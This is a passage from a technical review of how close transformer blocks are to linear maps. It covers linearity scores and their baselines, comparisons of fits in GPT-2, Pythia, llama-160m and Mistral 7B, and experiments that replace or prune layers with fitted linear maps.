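The small size of the updates is also a real and useful property of the network. Many interpretability methods read a vector from the middle of a model as though it came from the last layer, which could hardly work if every block replaced most of its input. The score is the right measure for someone who wants to predict the residual stream one layer ahead to within a few per cent of its variance.

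A high linearity score doesn't show that the block's own computation is the same for every input, because the skip connection has no weights and copies the input whatever the rest of the block does. Suppose a block adds Bx to half of its inputs x and subtracts Bx from the other half, where B is a fixed matrix. The two halves are otherwise alike, and the update has a tenth of the stream's norm. The halves cancel, so the best single matrix for the update is zero, yet the block's linearity score is 0.99. If the block instead added Bx to every input, the score would be 1, only 0.01 higher.

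The score can change even when the updates stay the same. Suppose a block consists of a feed-forward network with its normalisation and skip connection, and we multiply every vector entering the block by ten. Normalisation cancels the factor, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, so each token's update is unchanged. If the updates were as large as the original incoming vectors and had no linear relation to them, the score rises from 0.5 to 0.99.

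A few large coordinates can raise the linearity score, just as a larger stream does. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* notes that extremely large entries in the residual stream can grow without much changing what the next block computes. Suppose an update with no linear structure has half the output's norm, which gives a score of 0.75. Now add to the stream one coordinate that the block copies unchanged and that doesn't help predict the update. If its variance is 24 times that of all the other coordinates together, the score rises to 0.99.

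Layers that each make a small change can together make a large one. In the model of independent updates, where the layers score 0.90 on average, the embedding makes up only one thirty-third of the final squared norm, so a matrix fitted from the embedding to the last layer would score just 0.03. Relatively small updates can also matter for what the model predicts. When Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B, layers in the second half were as important for the current token's prediction as earlier ones, even though the later layers changed the stream less.

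### Baselines for a linearity score

The simplest baseline is the identity map, which predicts that the output will equal the input. On centred data its score is 1 − ‖U‖²/‖Y‖². The best matrix removes a share of the remaining error, and that share is exactly the update R²:

R²(U) = (linearity score − identity score) / (1 − identity score)

For instance, suppose two layers both have a linearity score of 0.99, but copying the input scores 0.99 for the first layer and 0.90 for the second. The update R² is then 0 for the first and 0.9 for the second. Scores near 1 need at least three decimal places, because with a norm ratio of 0.1, a score of 0.99 means an update R² of 0, while a score of 0.995 means an update R² of 0.5.

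Yom Din and colleagues also tested how copying affects the model's predictions. They replaced GPT-2's final vector with an estimate, made either by copying an earlier layer's vector or by applying a fitted matrix to it, and compared the most likely next token with the model's own choice. The fitted matrix matched the model's choice more often than copying did, by more than 20 per cent up to layer 44 of 48. However, they copied the vectors without centring them, so any constant that the layers add to every token counted as an error for copying. A fairer baseline would add a constant to the copied vectors too.

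A researcher should also report the linearity score for the update alone, because it can differ greatly between layers whose whole outputs have similar scores. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* reports values from 0.22 to 0.996 within GPT-2 for feed-forward outputs without their skip connection.

Both scores need a comparison with an untrained network of the same design, because some of the linearity comes from the architecture. Fernando and Guitchounts made this comparison using a randomly initialised OLMo 3 7B. They found that, beyond the first layer, the eigenvalues of its block Jacobians clustered near 1, as they would for the identity, so near-copying doesn't have to be learned. Razzhigaev and colleagues observed that linearity scores declined during pretraining, which supports the same conclusion.

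A matrix explains about 73 per cent of the variance in the update from a wide ReLU feed-forward network with random weights, no biases and Gaussian inputs, because ReLU(z) is strongly correlated with z. A trained network with an update R² of 0.7 would therefore be no more linear than this random one.

The untrained network has to match the trained one in its normalisation, skip connections and initialisation, because all three affect the norm ratio. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists several recent designs that limit the growth of the stream, including one that normalises each block's output again and one that splits the stream into several parallel ones. In experiments by Figliolia and Millidge, standard models reached norms up to 120 times those of a design that keeps the stream's length separate from its direction. If two designs have the same update R² but different norm ratios, the one whose updates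 are larger relative to the stream will have the lower linearity score.

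## Linear fits to what a block adds

Two 2026 preprints fit a matrix to what a block computes, leaving out the copied input. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Stuart Whipp fits the output of each feed-forward network. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Samuel Salfati fits the update of the whole block, including attention. Their results for GPT-2 look incompatible. Salfati reports an R² of about 0.95 throughout the model, while Whipp's values fall as low as 0.22.

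### Feed-forward networks in three small models

Whipp recorded the vectors entering and leaving every feed-forward network in GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m as the models processed Wikipedia text. All three models have 12 blocks and vectors of 768 numbers. Normalisation comes before the recorded input and attention is a separate part of the block, so the fit tests the feed-forward network alone. It splits the network's output g(x) into an affine part and a remainder:

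g(x) = Wx + b + ρ(x)

Whipp calculated the best W and b exactly, by least squares, and measured R² on the last 20 per cent of the tokens, which the fit had not used. The survey took about 15,000 tokens for each network and numbered the blocks from 0:

| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
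| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

In GPT-2, the best matrix almost perfectly predicts what block 2 adds but explains less than a quarter of the variance in what block 8 adds. Overfitting can't explain the high R² values, because a matrix that has fitted noise does worse on new tokens. With 12,000 fitting tokens, overfitting would lower the measured R² from a true value of 0.27 to about 0.22.

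Nine of GPT-2's 12 networks also score below about 0.73, the expected score for a wide ReLU network with random weights. The comparison is rough because GPT-2 uses a different activation function and its inputs aren't Gaussian, but it suggests that training made the middle networks less linear than they would be with random weights.

### What the profile depends on

GPT-2 and Pythia-160m are the same size and use the same activation function, GELU, yet the R² of block 1 is 0.95 in one and 0.45 in the other. The two profiles are more accurately described as unrelated than as opposite, Whipp's term, since the correlation between their 12 values is only −0.23. Pythia's profile correlates more strongly with that of llama-160m (0.68), which uses SwiGLU. The activation function therefore doesn't determine which networks are close to linear.

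Whipp goes further and concludes that linearity is "learned, not architectural". The comparison doesn't establish this, because GPT-2 and Pythia differ in more than their training. In Pythia, attention and the feed-forward network work in parallel, whereas in GPT-2 the feed-forward network receives the result of attention. The two models also represent token positions differently. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* finds a similar divide between the two families and attributes it to these design differences. It measures how much worse a model performs when matrices replace its feed-forward networks. GPT-2 is the more linear family by that measure, even though Pythia-160m has the higher average R² (0.79 against 0.57). Separating the effects of training and architecture would require training the same design several times, with different data and random starting weights, and comparing the profiles.

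The profile seems to be a property of the model, not of the text. When Whipp repeated the survey on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, the new profiles correlated with the Wikipedia ones at 0.95 or higher in every model. The average change in R² was between 0.03 and 0.07, although some individual blocks changed by up to about 0.20. All three corpora are English prose, so the result may not extend to computer code.

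The values for individual blocks are less certain. For block 10 of GPT-2, Whipp reports 0.67 in the survey, 0.74 in a run with 30,000 tokens, and 0.43 ± 0.06 in five-fold cross-validation. The gap between 0.67 and 0.43 is nearly four times the reported spread, and Whipp doesn't explain it. A difference of 0.2 between two blocks may therefore mean little, but the contrast between GPT-2's early and middle blocks is much larger.

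TinyLlama-1.1B, a larger model with vectors of 2,048 numbers, gave far weaker fits. In the two blocks tested, the matrix explained only 4 to 7 per cent of the output variance. The median output coordinate had a negative R² in both blocks (−0.02 and −0.21), so the coordinate's average would have predicted it better than the matrix did.

A small sample can also produce such values. The paper doesn't give TinyLlama's token count. If the fit used 12,000 tokens, a coordinate with no linear structure would score about −0.21 on new data, and one with a true R² of 0.2 would score about 0.04. Whipp treats the TinyLlama result as only an indication, and a fit on many more tokens might raise the scores considerably.

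### What the matrix leaves unexplained

Whipp also tested whether the remainder ρ(x) consists of a few simple products. He kept the best matrix fixed and added a rank-16 bilinear term, which can represent about 16 products of pairs of weighted sums of the inputs. Training stopped when the held-out score stopped improving, so the extra term could raise R² but not lower it.

The gain was below 0.01 in the median network, and the largest was 0.13, in block 2 of Pythia. It was uncorrelated with the size of the remainder (correlation 0.004 across all 36 networks). Where the matrix left more than 70 per cent of the variance in GPT-2 unexplained, the products explained less than one additional percentage point.

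This result rules out a few products but not products in general. A full quadratic function of 768 inputs can use 295,296 squares and products for each output. Each SwiGLU network in llama-160m forms 3,072 products, one for each gate. If these all contribute about equally, 16 products can't capture much of the total.

In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) used full quadratics to approximate a simpler network, which has one hidden layer and recognises handwritten digits. The quadratics explained over 95 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs. Belrose and Rigg evaluated the fit on artificial inputs that matched the means and covariances of the digit images, and they didn't test transformers. A full quadratic might still fail on GPT-2, but Whipp's probe doesn't show that it would.

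In another test, Whipp replaced the matrix with a small two-layer GELU network with twice as many parameters as the matrix but only a fraction of the original network's. This raised R² from 0.40 to 0.48 in block 1 of llama-160m and from 0.74 to 0.77 in block 10 of GPT-2. Making both layers bilinear added almost nothing more. Whipp suggests that the remainder is either of higher order or distributed over many parts of the network. The tests can't distinguish between the two.

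### Linear baselines that stop too early

All of these comparisons depend on finding the best matrix. Slow convergence may have lowered Zhao and colleagues' scores for BERT, and it is severe in GPT-2. In block 1, a linear layer that Whipp trained for 3,000 steps reached an R² of about 0.25, while the exact solution scores 0.95.

This happens because the inputs vary far more in some directions than in others. The condition number of their covariance, which is the largest variance along any direction divided by the smallest, is about 30 million. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* reports condition numbers of 10 million to 100 million for transformer activations and also computes its matrices directly instead of training them.

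In plain gradient descent, the error along each direction shrinks at a rate proportional to the variance in that direction, and the step size must be small enough for the direction with the most variance. Suppose one direction has a thousand times the variance of another, and each step halves the error along the first. Each step then removes only 0.05 per cent of the error along the second, so halving that error takes about 1,400 steps.

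A nonlinear model may not have the same difficulty, so a comparison between two trained models can be badly unfair. When Whipp trained the bilinear layer as a whole, the layer came close to the exact linear score within about 3,000 steps. At that point it would have appeared to beat the trained linear layer by 0.7, and one might have attributed the difference to multiplication, even though its real advantage over the best matrix in this block is 0.002.

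### One direction can carry the score

Even an exact, held-out R² depends mostly on the coordinates with the largest variance, so Whipp reports two more measures. The first, per-feature R², is calculated separately for each of the 768 output coordinates, as in Yom Din and colleagues' work, but Whipp summarises the values by their median. The second, effective rank, is the smallest k for which the best rank-k matrix reaches 90 per cent of the full R². A rank-1 matrix computes one weighted sum of the inputs and writes it along one output direction.

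| Network | R² | Median per-feature R² | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 0 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 202 |
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1 |
| GPT-2, block 2 | 0.996 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Pythia-160m, block 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 376 |
| Pythia-160m, block 3 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Pythia-160m, block 11 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 4 |
| llama-160m, block 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 193 |

Block 2 of GPT-2 has the highest R² of all 36 networks, 0.996, but the matrix explains only 16 per cent of the variance of its median coordinate. If the matrix predicts one direction perfectly and explains 16 per cent of the variance in everything else, that direction must hold about 99.5 per cent of the total variance. Block 0 of Pythia has a lower R² but is close to linear in most of its coordinates. Block 11 of Pythia shows that a low effective rank doesn't always mean that the other coordinates fit badly.

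Researchers had already found this problem when comparing token vectors. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate the cosine similarity of any two tokens. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports that a single coordinate accounts for 41 per cent of the variance of GPT-2's text embeddings.

Whipp attributes the dominant direction in GPT-2 to outlier features, which are coordinates with unusually large values at many tokens. Under the usual definition, a coordinate must exceed 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6 per cent of tokens, in nearly every text. The cause might instead be massive activations, which are single values roughly a thousand or more times the median that occur at only a few tokens. In GPT-2, massive activations occur only at the first token of a text. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024)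 distinguish them from outlier features in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In the two Llama 2 models they checked for both, no coordinate with massive activations was an outlier feature.

A few massive activations would be enough to produce a high R² with an effective rank of 1. Whipp divided the text into sequences of 128 tokens, so one token in 128 is the first in its sequence. If a network writes the value 1,000 into one coordinate at these tokens, and all coordinates otherwise have a variance of 1, that coordinate holds 91 per cent of the total variance. A matrix can predict most of that variance just by distinguishing first tokens from the rest.

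A network could get such a score while being strongly nonlinear. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) examines the feed-forward networks that write massive activations in Llama 2 7B. For the affected tokens, the output is roughly proportional to p², where p is the input's component along one particular direction. If p is close to 0 for ordinary tokens and close to 10 for first tokens, the line 10p passes through both groups and R² is nearly 1. But the slope of p² is about 0 for ordinary tokens and 20 for first tokens, so the line's slope of 10 is wrong for both. The paper also reports that the affected coordinates rise together in almost fixed ratios, so several of them could still amount to one direction.

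The positions of the low-rank networks partly support this explanation. In both Pythia-160m and llama-160m, these networks are in block 3 and the last block. In the Llama and Qwen models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues studied, one or two early steps write the massive activations and a few late ones cancel them. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the start of these activations in Llama 3.2 1B to a single feed-forward network in the second block.

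GPT-2 fits the pattern less well. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found three extreme coordinates at the first position and traced them to the first block's feed-forward network, which amplifies the signal for that position. The feed-forward networks in later blocks process the signal similarly but more weakly. In Whipp's data, however, the first block has an effective rank of 202, and the next two have a rank of 1. Repeating the fit without the first token of each sequence would show whether those tokens are responsible for the low ranks, but Whipp's paper reports no such test.

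### Whole-block updates in Mistral 7B

Salfati fitted a matrix from the residual stream entering a block to the block's update. In Mistral 7B, which has 32 blocks and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the update R² rose with depth:

| Block | 0 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update R² | 0.168 | 0.452 | 0.580 | 0.638 | 0.930 |

Salfati concludes that early blocks construct features nonlinearly and late blocks refine them almost linearly. The numbers may also have other causes.

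Attention is one reason the fit can be poor. The matrix receives only a token's own vector, so it can't predict what the block brings in from other tokens. If attention only copied the previous token's vector, the update would be linear in the vectors of the text, but the fit would still be poor wherever a word gives little information about the word before it. This matters most in the first block, where a token's vector contains no information about its context, so the low score there doesn't have to mean that the block is strongly nonlinear.

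The fitting method could also make R² rise with depth. Salfati used ridge regression, which discourages large entries in the matrix A by adding a penalty λ‖A‖² to the squared error. The paper doesn't state λ for these fits. A fixed penalty has more effect where the inputs are small, and the residual stream usually grows with depth. Suppose one input coordinate determines the update exactly, and λ equals the sum of that coordinate's squared values in an early block. Ridge regression then halves the correct coefficient, and R² is 0.75. If the coordinate is ten times larger in a later block, the same penalty lowers the coefficient by only 1 per cent, and R² is 0.9999.

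### Whether the scores are held out

Salfati's fits used 32 samples of 256 tokens, or 8,192 tokens in total, and the paper defines R² on the same data. It mentions held-out text for other measurements, such as perplexity, but not for this R². With 4,096 inputs and 8,192 tokens, least squares without a penalty would reach an R² of about 0.5 on pure noise when scored on the data used for the fit.

Two of the Mistral values, those for blocks 0 and 5, are below 0.5. Repeated words enter block 0 as identical vectors, so the matrix has fewer distinct inputs to fit, which lowers the score that noise would reach. That doesn't apply to block 5, whose score of 0.45 suggests that the ridge penalty was strong enough to limit overfitting, or that Salfati used held-out data after all.

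Without knowing the penalty strength λ, one can't correct the middle values. If the penalty was negligible, a score of 0.58 on fitted data would correspond to a true R² of about 0.16. A heavy penalty could have lowered a higher true value to 0.58.

The score of 0.93 for the last block is more reliable. Even without a penalty, it would correspond to a true R² of about 0.86, and Salfati found that replacing this block with a linear map raised perplexity on held-out text only slightly. The replacement had rank 773, so this result doesn't appear to depend on a single outlier direction, as the result for block 2 of GPT-2 does.

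### Why the GPT-2 figures differ

Salfati's table gives GPT-2 an R² of about 0.95 at every depth, including blocks 15, 25 and 31. GPT-2 has only 12 blocks, so this is presumably one rounded figure for the whole model. Whipp's 12 values average 0.57.

Overfitting explains little of the gap. GPT-2's vectors have only 768 numbers, so with 8,192 tokens overfitting would raise a true R² of 0.22 to about 0.29. Salfati's choice to fit the whole update does not obviously favour a higher score either. The whole update includes the effects of attention and normalisation, both of which add sources of error when fitting a single matrix. The fit could score higher only if the extra part were large and easy to predict.

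Salfati's formula for R² is a more likely cause. It divides the error by the update's total squared length without first subtracting the average update. If the block adds the same vector to every token, predicting that vector is easy and raises R². For example, if this constant part makes up 80 per cent of the squared length and the matrix predicts half of the variation around it, R² is 0.9, but subtracting the average first would give 0.5.

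GPT-2's updates may well contain a constant part, since Sun, Chen and colleagues found that massive activations lead attention to add nearly constant vectors to its output. But that part would have to make up about 94 per cent of the updates' squared length to explain the gap between a centred R² of 0.22 and an R² of 0.95, and neither preprint reports its size.

Salfati also limits the matrix's predictions to the output directions that together hold 95 per cent of the update's variance, and counts everything outside them as error. This caps R² at roughly 0.95. The GPT-2 figure is at that cap, so the method couldn't have shown differences between blocks that all fit well. The method may also ignore most directions if one or two hold nearly all the variance. Salfati found that two of 768 directions held 90 per cent of the variance of GPT-2's residual stream after block 3, although the updates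 themselves may be less concentrated.

A proper comparison of the two results would require a centred, held-out R² for both the feed-forward output and the whole update on the same tokens, with and without the first token of each text. For now, Whipp's values are the better evidence about GPT-2's feed-forward networks. Salfati's 0.95 depends too much on the formula used to calculate it to show that the whole updates are close to linear.

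## Replacing layers with linear maps

R² measures how much of a layer's output a matrix reproduces, but not whether the rest affects the model's performance. Researchers can test this by replacing the layer with the fitted map and measuring how much worse the model performs.

To replace a whole block, researchers record its inputs x and updates u(x) on some text, fit a matrix A and a constant vector b so that Ax + b approximates u(x), and run the model with x + Ax + b in place of x + u(x). They can also replace only the feed-forward network this way and leave the attention unchanged. They then measure the model's accuracy on benchmark questions or its perplexity, which is the exponential of its average loss per token. Increases in perplexity are easiest to judge as proportions, since adding 10 doubles a perplexity of 10 but raises one of 1,000 by only 1%.

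The natural baseline is deleting the block, which leaves only the skip connection and so tests the identity map alone. If deletion does as little damage as the fitted map, the model doesn't need the block's update on this test, and the successful swap doesn't show whether the update is linear.

In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati replaced the last block of Mistral 7B with a linear map that had 34 times fewer parameters, and perplexity on held-out text rose by 1.71. This is an increase of about 15 per cent, given the intact model's perplexity of 11.32 in another of his experiments. Deleting just the block's feed-forward network raised perplexity by 3.05, so the map evidently reproduced something useful. Replacing that network's output with its average raised perplexity by 4.51, even though the average approximates the output with less squared error than zero does. These figures come from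 only 16 text samples, and Salfati recommends at least 1,000 for evaluating models that people will use, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The last block is also an easy case, because no later block processes the map's errors.

### Linear shortcuts to the output

Researchers used linear maps to skip several layers before they used them to replace single blocks. The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, feeds a vector from the middle of a model straight into its output layer, skipping the remaining blocks. Yom Din and colleagues replaced the remaining blocks with matrices fitted to the later vector by least squares. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, replaces them with an affine map for each layer, trained to match the model's final predictions. Razzhigaev and colleagues cite all three as earlier work on the inner structure of transformers.

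Salfati tried similar shortcuts in Mistral 7B by attaching output layers, each a normalisation step and a matrix, partway through the model. At block 15, an untrained output layer agreed with the full model on the most likely token 5.5 per cent of the time, and a trained one 30.2 per cent. At block 27, close to the end, training raised agreement from 33.7 to 49.4 per cent. With much more training text, agreement reached 35 to 53 per cent across three models, so a lack of data explains some of the shortfall.

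### When fit and damage disagree

A good fit doesn't guarantee a harmless swap. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp replaced feed-forward networks one at a time with their best affine maps and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, without retraining:

| Feed-forward network | R² | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| llama-160m, block 0 | 0.96 | 76 |
| llama-160m, block 3 | 0.98 | 40 |
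| llama-160m, block 10 | 0.56 | 8.8 |
| Pythia-160m, block 0 | 0.92 | 52 |
| Pythia-160m, block 1 | 0.45 | 63 |
| GPT-2, block 0 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| GPT-2, block 10 | 0.67 | 5.5 |

The intact llama-160m has a perplexity of about 41. The swap in block 0 nearly triples it, although the linear map explains 96 per cent of the output variance. In block 10, a map with a much worse fit raises perplexity far less. GPT-2 starts at about 64, and replacing its block 1 raises perplexity by less than 2 per cent. A second run with more tokens gave an increase of 0.77. The swap in block 0 of llama-160m also raised perplexity by 72 points on *Moby-Dick*, so the pattern isn't limited to Wikipedia.

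TinyLlama-1.1B shows the opposite mismatch. The best maps explained only 4 to 7 per cent of the variance in the two networks Whipp tested, but swapping in the maps raised perplexity by only 2.9 to 5.1 from a baseline of 19.8. A map that explains so little variance is almost a constant. Either these networks contribute little to the predictions on this text, or the small part that the maps capture is what matters for those predictions. Deleting the same networks would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

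R² can also understate the importance of small nonlinear effects. When Whipp added the rank-16 bilinear term to the map for block 0 of llama-160m, R² rose by only 0.002, but the damage from the swap fell from 76 points to 43. In block 3 the damage fell from 40 points to 12. Much of the damage therefore came from a tiny share of the variance that no linear map could predict.

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, derive an approximation that explains how this can happen. Let δₜ be the error that a replacement leaves in the residual stream at token t, and let gₜ be the gradient of the model's loss with respect to that token's vector. They estimate the damage from

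score = Σ (gₜ · δₜ)², summed over tokens

The score counts an error only if it points in a direction in which the loss changes, whereas R² counts every error by its squared length, whatever its direction. An error of length 1 along the gradient therefore adds to the score, while an error of length 10 at right angles to the gradient adds nothing.

In tests on four models, runs of consecutive layers were each replaced with a linear map, and the score's rank correlation with the actual increase in loss was between 0.53 and 0.86. The correlation was only −0.21 to 0.36 for the cosine distance between a run's input and output, a common guide to which layers to remove. Plain squared error ranked runs inconsistently from model to model. The score's derivation assumes small errors, so it may not apply to a replacement that triples perplexity.

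### Linear maps compared with deletion

Much of the evidence on replacing whole blocks comes from pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller and faster. Razzhigaev and colleagues removed the layers with the highest linearity scores one after another. They also tried replacing these layers with linear approximations trained to reproduce the original layers' outputs, a procedure called distillation. They trained the replacements on short children's stories and found that these raised perplexity on Wikipedia text less than deleting the layers did.

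The choice of layers makes this result difficult to interpret. A high linearity score often means a small update, so the selected layers may be ones that change their input little. It would then be unsurprising that removing a few of them does little harm, whether or not their updates are linear. The extra training may also account for some of the advantage of linear replacement over deletion.

Bahri, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-LLM*, removed a quarter of the blocks from four models, choosing the blocks by each of six criteria in turn, and then fitted an affine map to each missing update without further training. The maps raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks in 22 of the 24 cases, but the median gain was under two percentage points. In the other two cases, both with Vicuna 7B, accuracy fell by 0.5 and 4.4 points.

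The gain from the linear maps depended heavily on which blocks they replaced. The intact Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.0 per cent. With one criterion for choosing blocks, the maps raised accuracy from 43.3 to 59.1 per cent. When blocks were chosen by their effect on perplexity instead, deletion alone left accuracy at 61.2 per cent, and the maps added only one point. Choosing blocks by perplexity thus preserved more accuracy, even without maps, than using maps with the first criterion.

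Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, replaced several consecutive blocks with a single matrix. To avoid adding parameters, they applied the matrix T only to the feed-forward output m of the last block before the gap. If r is the residual stream just before that output joins it, the model continues with r + Tm. Setting T to the identity gives plain deletion. They removed eight of Llama 3 8B's 32 blocks and restricted T in different ways:

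| Replacement | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 3.1 | 0.70 |
| Deletion | 2,217 | 0.58 |
| Orthogonal matrix | 701 | 0.60 |
| Diagonal matrix | 89 | 0.62 |
| Any matrix | 21 | 0.62 |

Perplexity here measures how well the model predicts the last words of LAMBADA passages. A diagonal matrix can only rescale each coordinate, but it prevented most of the damage from deletion. Shopkhoev and colleagues conclude that correct scaling matters more than rotation. This would make sense if the missing blocks normally enlarge the residual stream, because deleting them would then leave later blocks with vectors that are too short. Much of a linear map's advantage over deletion may therefore come from restoring the scale, while reproducing little of the missing computation. The full matrix did better, but perplexity was still nearly seven times that of the intact model.

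With a quarter of the model removed, the method retained 88 per cent of the original accuracy in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 92 per cent at 8 billion and 97 per cent at 70 billion. The blocks in larger models may be closer to linear, or larger models may just have more blocks that they can do without. The comparison doesn't include results for deleting blocks without replacing them at each size, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

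Linear replacement beat deletion in the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, as well as in decoders. After 25 per cent compression, accuracy on a simple image classification task was 78 per cent with the linear map and 69 per cent with deletion, compared with 96 per cent for the intact encoder.

Su and colleagues used the same kind of map in a much larger comparison. They divided four models into groups of two layers and evaluated about 53,000 combinations of removed groups, both with and without linear maps. In Llama 3.1 8B, deleting the best set of 12 layers gave a perplexity of 84, which the maps reduced to 44. But in Gemma 3 4B the maps raised perplexity from 47 to 51 for the best set of eight layers, and in Qwen3 14B from 23 to 26. A fitted map can therefore be worse than no map. Choosing the layers with the maps in place gave perplexities of 38 for Gemma and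 19 for Qwen, so the failures depended on which layers the maps replaced.

### Several replacements at once

Salfati's successful swap in Mistral involved one block. When he replaced five blocks in succession, R² fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151. He attributes this partly to the residual stream, which carries each map's error forward so that errors add up. He also points to distribution shift, in which the inputs to later blocks change and make the later linear fits less accurate.

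Salfati doesn't say which model this was. GPT-2 seems likely, because he reports an R² of about 0.95 for all its blocks. If it was GPT-2, perplexity would have roughly quadrupled from 47. If it was Mistral, and he worked backwards from the last block, R² would have fallen even without distribution shift, because it is lower in earlier blocks.

If the inputs did shift, the fall in R² is evidence against uniformity. If a block applied one affine map to every vector, the fitted map would match it perfectly on the shifted inputs too. The evidence is weaker for a whole block, because a single-token map may also miss more of what attention contributes after a shift.

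Replacing several blocks doesn't always cause a collapse. When Shopkhoev and colleagues replaced eight blocks of an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, perplexity on LAMBADA was 6.0 with eight separate maps and 9.9 with a single map. In Llama 3 8B, eight maps did worse than one, with perplexities of 38 and 21. They selected blocks whose outputs resembled their inputs and used far more text than Salfati. Either difference could explain the milder damage.

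Damage also compounds when layers are deleted without being replaced by linear maps. Su and colleagues found that deleting two nearby groups of layers usually increased the loss by more than the sum of the increases from deleting each group alone. The exceptions were a few critical groups, mostly early ones, whose removal alone more than doubled perplexity. A single map fitted across several consecutive layers can account for their combined effect. When they removed 12 layers from Llama 3.1 8B, using maps reduced the share of the damage due to such interactions from 57 to 28 per cent.

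Distribution shift can do harm because later maps no longer suit their inputs or because the remaining original blocks handle unfamiliar vectors badly. If unsuitable maps were the main problem, refitting them in the modified model should help. Su and colleagues refitted them in two ways. Fitting each new map to the intact model's vectors raised perplexity by 1 to 16 per cent. Fitting it to what the replaced layers would have produced from the altered inputs lowered perplexity by about 5 per cent in Qwen3 1.7B and changed it by at most 1.5 per cent in Llama. Outdated maps were therefore a minor problem in these models.

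How the remaining blocks respond is harder to test. Bahri and colleagues attribute much of the harm from pruning to distribution shift and show that their maps bring the vectors closer to the original ones. But a good map also restores information that later blocks need, so we can't tell from its success which correction helped. Su and colleagues replaced each missing group with its average update, found that nearby removals still interacted, and concluded that distribution shift was not the cause. However, their test corrects only the average of the vectors, so the spread of the vectors and the relations between coordinates could still have shifted.

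### Retraining after the swap

Retraining can make a linear replacement look better than the original layer. Whipp trained each fitted map for 200 steps on Wikipedia text and kept the rest of the model fixed. In two of the three networks below, perplexity fell below that of the unmodified model. As a control, he gave the original feed-forward network the same training:

| Network | Map, before training | Map, after training | Original, after training |
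|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 1 | +0.77 | −6.92 | −20.70 |
| GPT-2, block 10 | +4.70 | +2.02 | −20.39 |
| llama-160m, block 1 | +16.21 | −5.64 | −16.01 |

All values are changes from the unmodified model's perplexity. In the control, training on Wikipedia text lowered perplexity even without a swap. In GPT-2, this training helped the original networks much more than the maps. In llama-160m, it lowered perplexity more with the map (21.9 points, against 16.0 with the original network), but perplexity with the map was much higher before training and remained higher afterward. In block 1 of GPT-2, perplexity is 13.8 points higher with the trained map than with the original network after the same training, although the swap added less than one point before training. This gap reflects more than nonlinearity, because the original network has eight times as many parameters and can adapt more to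 the new text.

The least-squares matrix may not be the best linear replacement, so if it fails, a different matrix may still work. In a pruned Llama 2 7B, Shopkhoev and colleagues trained only the inserted matrix, and perplexity fell from 22.4 to 5.4. Training the whole model lowered it to 4.9, compared with 3.4 for the intact model. Training the matrix alone removed about three quarters of the loss increase caused by pruning, and the replacement was still linear. They didn't retrain the intact model for comparison, so some of the gain may come from the additional training itself.

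### Dependence on the text and the test

Whether a linear map is an adequate replacement depends on what the model has to do. Su and colleagues removed two different sets of eight layers from Llama 3.1 8B and fitted the same kind of map to both. They had chosen one set for its low perplexity on Wikipedia text, and the other, using the criterion from *ReplaceMe*, for the similarity of its input and output vectors. They then tested both models on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions:

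| Model | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 13.7 | 68.4% |
| Layers chosen for perplexity | 22.6 | 27.0% |
| Layers chosen for similar vectors | 40.4 | 66.3% |

The model with the lower perplexity answered the questions little better than chance (25 per cent). The other model kept almost all its accuracy despite much higher perplexity. The layers missing from the first model were essential for the exam questions, although its perplexity on Wikipedia text alone would suggest that the linear maps had replaced them fairly well.

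The text used to fit the matrix also affects accuracy. In tests by Shopkhoev and colleagues, a pruned Llama 3 8B answered 89 per cent of science questions correctly with a matrix fitted to similar questions and 86 per cent with one fitted to general instructions. If the removed blocks applied one affine map, and the matrix were applied to the whole residual stream, fitting to any sufficiently varied text should give the same matrix. But the matrix in *ReplaceMe* is applied only to a feed-forward output, so its best values could change with the text even if the blocks were affine.

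Even a swap that succeeded on every available test would show only that a linear map was good enough for those inputs. If a block's update has a linear part that later blocks use and a strongly nonlinear part that doesn't affect them, a linear map could replace the block without changing the model's output, even though the block was far from linear. Tests can also miss small nonlinear effects that later blocks do use. For example, replacing x + 0.01 sin(100x) with x would pass any test that tolerates errors of 0.01, even though the two functions have very different slopes.

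## The Jacobian as a layer's linear description at one input

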